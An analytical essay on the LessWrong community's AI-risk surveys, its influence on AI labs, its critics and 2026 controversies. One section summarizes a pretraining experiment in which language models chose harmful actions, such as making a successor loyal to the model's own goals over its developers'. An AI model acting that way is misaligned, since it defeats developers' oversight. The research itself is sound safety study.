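These numbers are a poor measure of the community's size. Only 61 people answered the survey in 2020, although the site had recovered from its decline by then. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 172 of the 186 responses came in the first week, so the survey mostly reached people who happened to be around when it opened. Screwtape attributed the 2024 drop partly to a busy December that left less time for publicity. By comparison, *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports that 5,975 people answered the survey on Alexander's blog, which goes out by email to every subscriber.

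The next survey was open until at least January 7, 2026, according to *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025). Screwtape planned to write up the results later that month but doesn't seem to have published them. They would include little about members' use of AI, because Screwtape dropped the previous year's questions about language models to shorten the survey. In the 2024 survey, 59% of respondents used a language model at least once a day, and only 3% had never used one directly.

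### What members feared, and when

The table gives the answers that bear most directly on AI.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Most feared catastrophe | 2011: engineered pandemic 17.8%, AI 16.5%. 2012: engineered pandemic 23%, AI 13.5% |
| Year of the Singularity (median) | 2009: 2067. 2011: 2080. 2023: 2040. 2024: 2040 |
| Year when AI can do experts' intellectual work (median) | 2023: 2030 |
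| Chance that a catastrophe kills over 90% of people by 2100 (median) | 2009: 20%. 2011: 20%. 2023: about 35%. 2024: 30% |

Members surveyed in 2011 and 2012 were more worried about engineered pandemics than about AI. In 2011 AI came second, 14 votes behind pandemics, and in 2012 it fell to third, behind environmental collapse as well. One reader of *2011 Survey Results* thought the 2011 result looked bad for Yudkowsky's institute. Of the respondents, 38.5% had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% considered AI the greatest danger. The reader wondered whether the institute had explained the danger badly or whether the respondents were right not to rank AI first.

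Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about how fast AI would improve. In the 2009 *Survey Results*, 114 members had an opinion on what the Singularity would be like, and 75% of them chose Yudkowsky's version, a sudden takeoff, over Hanson's. But their typical date for it was almost sixty years away.

In the 2023 survey, the heading of the question about catastrophe suggested that people should give the probability of one, but the text asked for the probability of reaching 2100 without one. The median answer was 65%, which means a 35% chance of catastrophe if most people followed the text, or 65% if they followed the heading. Screwtape fixed the question in 2024 and got a median of 30% for catastrophe, so most people had probably followed the text in 2023.

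None of these figures is a P(doom), because the question covers nuclear war, pandemics and any other cause as well as AI, and leaves out a future in which AI takes control but lets people live. The median also doesn't show all of the change in the answers. The average probability of catastrophe was 27% in 2009, 32% in 2011 and 39% in 2024.

The dates for the Singularity need even more care. A few extreme answers can distort the mean, as in 2009, when one person wrote 100,000 AD and pulled it to 9,899. The median resists extreme answers, but missing answers can still bias it. Members who didn't expect a Singularity could leave the question blank, and only 201 of the 279 people who responded in 2024 gave a date. If all 78 others thought it would come very late or never, the true median would be between 2040 and 2060. Some of them surely skipped the question for other reasons, so that range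 is an upper limit.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. In the 2023 survey, members expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030 but didn't expect the Singularity until 2040. The 2011 survey's date of 2080 was for the Singularity, so comparing it with 2030 shows a change of fifty years, ten of which come from asking about a different event.

### Safety leaders and AI researchers

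People who worked on AI also gave dates, sometimes much earlier ones. In January 2011, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled participants at a conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, from about 41% of those present. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, according to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*. That is thirty years before LessWrong members expected the Singularity, although human-level AI is a less demanding milestone.

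Larger surveys of AI researchers have found less concern about catastrophe than LessWrong members might expect. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the same as in 2016. But 48% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave zero. Their combined forecast for human-level AI had barely changed since 2016, moving from 2061 to 2059.

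A later survey of 2,778 researchers again found a median of about 5%, according to AlexChalk's (2025) *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, which asked for more recent surveys. A similar study with somewhat different wording had found 2%. Many researchers took the subject seriously despite the low median. In an earlier survey, reported in AI Impacts' *Some survey results*, nearly half wanted more work on safety, and only 11% thought the field already gave it too much priority.

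AI safety leaders are far more worried. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of such leaders agreed to have their answers published. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Only 22% of the leaders gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2030, but 73% gave it that chance by 2035. The table compares their median answers with those of the other two groups.

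| Group | Milestone | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Human-level AI: 2059 | Extremely bad long-run effect of AI: 5% |
| LessWrong members, 2024 | Singularity: 2040 | Over 90% of people killed by 2100, from any cause: 30% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | AGI: 2033 | Extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100: 25% |

The leaders' 25% is five times the researchers' 5%, and differences in wording probably can't account for all of that. The leaders answered four years later, after a great deal of progress in AI. People who think AI is likely to be disastrous are also more likely to go into AI safety, while researchers who build AI have reasons to think well of their own work, so neither group is neutral.

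Even within such a group, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Only 44 of the roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk who were sent an earlier poll answered it, and the organizer warned that people's views might have affected whether they answered. LessWrong members look closer to the safety leaders than to the researchers, but members and leaders were asked about different disasters, so the members' slightly higher figure doesn't mean that they are more afraid of AI.

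### Did members change their minds?

A group's average opinion can change because people change their minds or because different people join and leave. Many people have joined and left LessWrong. The average survey respondent was 27.16 years old in 2009 and 27.18 in 2011. If the same people had answered both times, the average would have risen by about two and a half years rather than one week. By 2024, half of the respondents had been in the community for five years or less, and only 17 of the 257 who answered that question had been there for more than fifteen.

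The makeup of survey respondents has also changed, with the share who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences rising from 23% in 2011 to 41% in 2024. Screwtape suspects that small surveys attract the most committed people, who are more worried about AI. One reader of *2011 Survey Results* measured commitment by combining karma, years in the community and how much of the Sequences a person had read. By this measure, more committed members expected the Singularity sooner, gave humanity worse odds of reaching 2100, and more often named AI as the most likely cause of disaster.

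Suppose, for illustration, that people who have read the Sequences always put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and everyone else always puts it at 25%. If the share of readers rises from 23% to 41%, the average estimate rises from 28.5% to 31.2% without anyone changing their mind. That increase is noticeable but much smaller than the rise in the average since 2009.

Publicity also affects who answers the survey. In December 2023, responses rose more on the day two rationalist podcasts mentioned the survey than they did later that month, when LessWrong put a banner on its front page. Some of the podcasts' listeners may have quite different views from daily LessWrong readers.

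In a random sample of 61 people, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with less than 2 in a sample of 3,083. But a bigger sample doesn't help if the people who volunteer differ from those who don't, so even the large 2016 survey may not represent the typical reader.

The change in dates for the Singularity is too large to dismiss on these grounds. Screwtape found that the median date in 2022 was earlier than the first quartile in 2016. Self-selection alone could explain this only if at least half of the 2022 respondents resembled the quarter who gave the earliest dates in 2016. With only 186 respondents that isn't impossible, but the 2023 survey had three times as many, recruited in a different way, and its median was still 2040. Members almost certainly came to expect the Singularity much sooner, although the surveys can't show how much of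 this was persuasion and how much was new people.

A forecast of an earlier date isn't necessarily more accurate. The 2023 survey included a few questions whose answers would be known by the end of 2024, including whether GPT-5 would be released by then. The median respondent gave this a 60% chance, but OpenAI didn't release the model until August 2025.

The surveys' data on work and study also support the claim that the community moved toward AI. About 4% of respondents worked on AI or studied it in 2011, compared with about 15% in 2024. Some may have changed careers after reading LessWrong, and others may have found the site because they already worked in the field. But AI is less dominant among members than on the front page. When Screwtape asked in 2024 whether respondents considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, 24% answered yes, 29% "sorta" and 47% no.

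## The community's influence and its critics

Several AI company leaders encountered the community's ideas before they had companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were starting DeepMind when they spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, an annual conference held by Yudkowsky's institute. Through the conference they met Peter Thiel, a technology investor who was helping to fund the institute, and his fund became one of DeepMind's first backers.

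In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he may also have enjoyed giving a critic unwanted credit.

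Some donors funded both the warnings about AI and the companies building it. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime donor to MIRI, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Some of the staff overlapped too. Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, and so did Dario Amodei before he co-founded Anthropic. But Amodei had questioned a good deal of MIRI's strategy when Yudkowsky explained it to him in 2013.

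### Four companies out of five

Lightcone Infrastructure told donors that at least four of the five biggest AI companies had leaders who had "clearly been heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong", and gave its evidence in a footnote.

| Company | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| DeepMind | Legg posted on LessWrong early and credits Yudkowsky for his work on AGI. Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit |
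| OpenAI | LessWrong ideas influenced the founders and early staff. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever attended a rationality workshop in 2015 |
| xAI | Elon Musk has read LessWrong and was influenced by *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that drew on it |
| Anthropic | A substantial fraction of the leaders read LessWrong or write for it |
| Meta | None |

The evidence of influence is good for DeepMind, or at least for Legg. Influence on Anthropic is plausible, since people who keep reading a forum presumably get something from it. The case for OpenAI is weaker. Sutskever had helped build the neural network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012, so a workshop three years later can't have drawn him to neural networks. He also left OpenAI in 2024. Musk may have got most of these ideas secondhand. Leaders at four of the companies have certainly encountered LessWrong's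 ideas, but the evidence supports "heavily influenced" well for only one or two of them.

Influence outside the companies is harder to trace. Matt Clifford, a British investor who helped prepare an international summit on AI, noticed that people he met in China used much the same categories of AI risk as a LessWrong post. He said he didn't know how much of the resemblance was due to LessWrong. They could have taken the categories from LessWrong or from papers that both groups read, or worked them out themselves by thinking about the same problem.

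### Did the warnings speed up AGI?

Altman's remark summarizes an old charge against the community, that anyone who argues AGI is possible and could take over the world also tells ambitious people that it is worth building. The warnings give each of them a reason to hurry, because someone less careful might build it first. Yudkowsky himself used this excuse for hurrying until about 2002.

The companies' history fits the charge fairly well. Musk and Altman started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop AGI, and OpenAI became Google's competitor. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic, which became a competitor to OpenAI.

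The usual reply is that somebody would have built these systems anyway. The 2012 image-recognition network came from the University of Toronto, and Google was already investing in neural networks before it bought DeepMind. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026) overstates the movement's influence when it traces the "intellectual DNA" of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to it, because the machine-learning methods came from elsewhere. The community may well have changed who started the race and when, but it is much harder to argue that the race would not have happened without it.

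An earlier AGI could also come with more people working on safety. Suppose that without the warnings, 100 safety researchers would have had ten years before AGI arrived, and that with the warnings, 200 have nine years. The total rises from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,800. But some safety research can only be done on advanced models, and a researcher who joins a company may end up improving its products, so the extra researcher-years might not make up for the lost year.

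Some members accept part of the blame. Yudkowsky regards the founding of OpenAI as a disaster. Lightcone Infrastructure's list of the community's worst ideas includes the view that people should solve alignment instead of trying to avoid building superintelligence for a long while. The list also includes the belief that neural networks weren't promising, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the forum was the source of modern AI.

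### Who read "AI 2027"

The community's largest public audience came from *AI 2027*. By December 2025 its website had about 10 million views, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, and the two most popular videos about it had about 13 million between them. The US vice president had read it. Lightcone guessed that around 100 million people had read or watched something about the scenario, but that estimate must count some people several times.

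About 5 million visitors spent 745,423 hours on the site, or roughly nine minutes each. The scenario takes much longer than that to read, so most visitors probably read only part of it. Lightcone calculated that buying as many page views through advertising would have cost about $20 million, but that figure doesn't measure what anyone did after reading. Lightcone claimed about 30% of the credit for the project's impact, while the forecasters estimated Lightcone's share at closer to 15%.

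One donor to Lightcone was unsure whether the community's visibility was good. The donor wrote that politicians might listen to a warning about AI from a distinguished professor but ignore the same warning from "nerdy weirdos like many of us". In that case, it might have been better if LessWrong had never existed, the donor wrote.

### Could stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Language models learn from text that includes many stories and papers about AIs that lie, seize power and kill people. Alex Turner, among others, worried that a model might learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave. If so, LessWrong's writing about dangerous AI could be making the community's predictions come true.

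Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

- One read ordinary web text.
- One read the same text with most discussion of AI removed, along with unfriendly fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the documents.
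- One read ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that chose a harmful action.
- One read ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that considered a harmful action and chose a good one.

The invented documents made up about 1% of the text and included news articles, research papers and science fiction. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, adapted from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. About two thirds of the questions came from articles, and the team wrote invented documents for these. They held out the rest, which came from textbooks. The table gives the share of harmful choices.

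| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI reduced harmful choices on both sets of questions, which supports Turner's worry. Adding harmful examples had a much smaller effect. It had no effect on the textbook questions, and on the other set it raised the rate of harmful choices from slightly below 50% to about 50%, the rate expected from random choice.

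The researchers then trained all four models as chatbots in the same way. After this training, the model that had read the harmful examples made fewer harmful choices than the one that had read ordinary text, perhaps because behavior a model already recognizes is easier to train away. Some of the damage lasted when the researchers added the harmful examples only near the end of the basic training. The model that had read good examples kept its advantage. When the researchers also told the chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose harmful actions 9% of the time, against 34% for the model that had read ordinary text.

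This is a careful experiment on small models. The team had the budget for only one training run of each kind, and the chatbot training was much simpler than large companies' training. A model that picks the right answer from two may also still behave badly when it works for hours with tools.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about LessWrong in particular. The filter removed material ranging from technical papers to robot films. The harmful examples came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 4 billion words, the equivalent of four million 1,000-word blog posts. LessWrong would need more than 400 years to produce that many, even at the rate of November 2025, an unusually busy month.

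If the results hold for larger models, community members need not stop writing about the dangers of AI. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of AIs behaving well helped far more than removing examples of AIs behaving badly, and most of the good examples mention the temptation to misbehave. Anthropic's success with stories about well-behaved AIs supports the same conclusion. The idea for the experiment also came partly from the community, since the paper's acknowledgments credit essays by Turner, Nostalgebraist and Janus.

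### What academic critics found

In 2023 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share standards for what counts as knowledge and sustain the network by recruiting and teaching others. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, draws on their account of an energetic but insular community that grew up mostly outside universities. Its members have their own terminology and key texts, and many depend on the same funders.

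Much of this is easy to recognize on LessWrong. Newcomers have to learn words such as "thingspace". One critic, who values Lightcone's conference campus, argued that the forum encourages groupthink by weighting votes and letting authors moderate the comments on their own posts. But members agree more about which questions matter than about the answers. Pope and Yudkowsky, for example, disagree almost completely about the chance of doom.

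Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a more hostile argument in 2024. They grouped rationalism with effective altruism, longtermism, transhumanism and three related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They traced them all to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement, pointing to a shared interest in ranking people by intelligence and creating improved beings. In Silva and Oduro's summary, these movements promise a technological paradise and warn of an apocalypse, and fear of the apocalypse drives members to build superintelligence first. Gebru and Torres wanted researchers to build systems that perform defined tasks and can be tested properly.

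Rationalists usually answer that the acronym lumps together people who want opposite things, including some who want to build AGI quickly and some who want to ban it. They also say that an idea's origins don't make it false. Both answers are fair, but the first is incomplete, because Yudkowsky has held both positions. In 1999 he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, for reasons close to the ones Gebru and Torres describe. Gebru and Torres's advice about defined tasks is a claim about engineering, and whether it is right doesn't depend on the history of anyone's ideas.

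Silva and Oduro went on to measure what safety researchers study. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, which put discrimination under ethics and loss of control under safety. Each paper could have only one main subject, so a paper mainly about a racist chatbot would count as ethics even if its writers called it safety research. The growth figures are more informative, as is the finding that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. But the study covers a whole academic field, and most people in that field may never have posted on LessWrong.

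### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to create it. A well-meaning AI might do this because the threat would have made people work harder and brought the AI's benefits sooner. On this reasoning, hearing the argument puts the listener in danger. People later named the argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

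The argument has serious flaws. Once the AI exists, punishing anyone would use up resources and couldn't change the past. The threat could only work if people predicted it and gave in, so the AI has no reason to threaten someone who refuses to respond to such threats. One can also imagine an AI that punishes everyone who *did* help, and nothing in the argument shows that the first AI is more likely.

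Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. He later said he had never accepted the argument, and had been angry that someone would publish an idea they thought was dangerous. The ban made the basilisk famous and led many outsiders to think that LessWrong members believed in it.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, compared the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to lose if they don't. She treated it as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular. Her account is a good description of the story and of why it frightened some people, but it doesn't show that other arguments about AI have the same form. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction isn't relying on a tiny chance of an enormous punishment.

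Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, found another connection between the forum and religious ideas about AI. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, had a 43,000-word conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus about consciousness. He opened with a prompt from LessWrong that told the model, in a whisper, that nobody would see its reply if it whispered too. Claude answered with a story about an AI called Charlie that longed to speak more freely. Shanahan and Singler see the model as playing a character, much as Janus did, and they trace its imagery to scripture, science fiction and online communities.

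### Cult-like conduct, killings and FTX

Raymond Arnold held the first Secular Solstice in 2011 for nineteen friends in a New York apartment. In December 2025, nearly 500 people came to the one in Berkeley, which had a live band and a choir of 28. Arnold told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a critical essay by a software engineer, describes the evening in detail and calls the Solstice the community's principal feast day. Arnold has described his own role as that of a "village priest".

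People usually call a group a cult when nobody may contradict its leader and leaving is hard, not because it has a holiday with songs and candles. LessWrong members upvoted Karnofsky's attack on Yudkowsky's institute, and those who left for their own blogs left without much trouble. Smaller groups around the forum could still have been much worse. Duncan reports that former participants in some psychological workshops describe them as coercive. The forum's openness doesn't refute those accounts, and each deserves its own investigation.

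The most serious charge concerns a small splinter group that the press calls the Zizians. Duncan writes that its members "have been linked to six deaths", which is a weaker claim than saying that courts have convicted them of six killings. The group drew on some of the community's ideas about decision-making, but it had turned against the community's institutions years earlier, and in 2019 some of its members protested at an event held by the Center for Applied Rationality. It is reasonable to ask whether people missed warning signs, but much less reasonable to infer that arguments about AI make readers violent, since thousands of people have read them and only a handful joined the group.

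Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent effective altruist. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic and gave money to many projects on AI risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers. Lightcone Infrastructure put off a $1 million interest payment because the collapse had disrupted its funding.

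It is plausible that Bankman-Fried's beliefs caused his crimes, because someone who thinks the whole future is at stake can excuse a great deal, but this is an inference. A group that took his money before FTX collapsed did not necessarily know where it came from. The affair is good evidence that people who prided themselves on their judgment misjudged their richest supporter, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

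### The argument of autumn 2026

These charges reached a much larger audience after September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly, and that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

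In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's thread within five days. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building AI. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action, and Musk described the whole episode as a psychological operation.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel also suspected a plan. He has spent decades trying to build AGI and once worked with Yudkowsky's institute. Goertzel found that Coxon had been a fellow at a London college for political technology in 2021, before working on large language models. Coxon had also reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from an effective altruist foundation in 2022, though Goertzel admitted that the exact figure was "online gossip". Coxon had told *Time* that he hoped to do work like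 that of the AI Futures Project.

If these details are right, Coxon was worried about AI before he joined the companies, and the popular story of a programmer suddenly alarmed by his own work is misleading. The details don't show that anyone else planned his resignation. According to Duncan, he left two months before his shares vested and gave them up, which is some evidence that he wasn't following a publicity plan.

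Other writers were more interested in the movement than in Coxon. In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao recalled being the community's neighbor since about 2006, when both were blogging. He used to find its members easy to ignore, but now thought they were "too big and consequential" for that. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, the journalist Josh Marshall noticed that rationalists and their allies were everywhere among both the people building AI and those warning about it.

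Williams (2026) concluded in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that somebody else should lead the opposition. The financial part of this worry is easy to support. In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure predicted that Anthropic employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. Safety groups that hope for some of that money have a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if everyone involved is sincere.

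### Criticism of people and criticism of claims

In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Marshall called the popular versions of rationalist and longtermist ideas absurd, and said it gave him pause that so many people predicting doom belonged to these movements. But he added that this doesn't justify concluding that "AI is fine".

Criticism of the people matters when they ask others to take their claims on trust. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn of danger if it is real as if it isn't. Five experts who reached that view independently would multiply the odds of danger by 2⁵, or 32. If all five took it from the same essays without checking it, together they might only double the odds. Ahmed's description of an insular community is therefore relevant to how much weight Hubinger's 10% deserves, but not to arguments that readers can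 check or experiments that others can repeat.

Few safety researchers seem to be replicating each other's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations. The study was a small pilot coded by one person, and it concerns the field as a whole rather than LessWrong. But if a quarter of all alignment papers cited such checks, a random sample of ten would include none of those papers only about 6% of the time. This criticism directly concerns whether the field's claims are true, and researchers could answer it by checking each other's work.

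Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker spent the autumn arguing over both kinds of criticism. On September 20 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate and accused him of dismissing people who fear AI as paranoid men with unconventional lifestyles. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he thinks debates reward showmanship. He denied attacking anyone personally, but stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous".

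Pinker argued mainly that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising until it becomes omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will be more intelligent than humans in the same ordinary sense. He cited studies that found a general factor of ability in rats and primates, and pointed out that the AI models best at translation also tend to be best at poetry and forecasting.

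He then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially, and the length of the tasks it can do has since doubled every few months. Alexander clearly wins on the forecasts. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because a machine that reasons brilliantly may have to wait for results, as Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky. The length of that wait depends on the AI and can't be judged from either man's character.

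Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He noted that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the scenario's most likely year, was about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030, so nobody can check that part of the forecast for several years. Alexander's belief that models would keep getting smarter has already come true.
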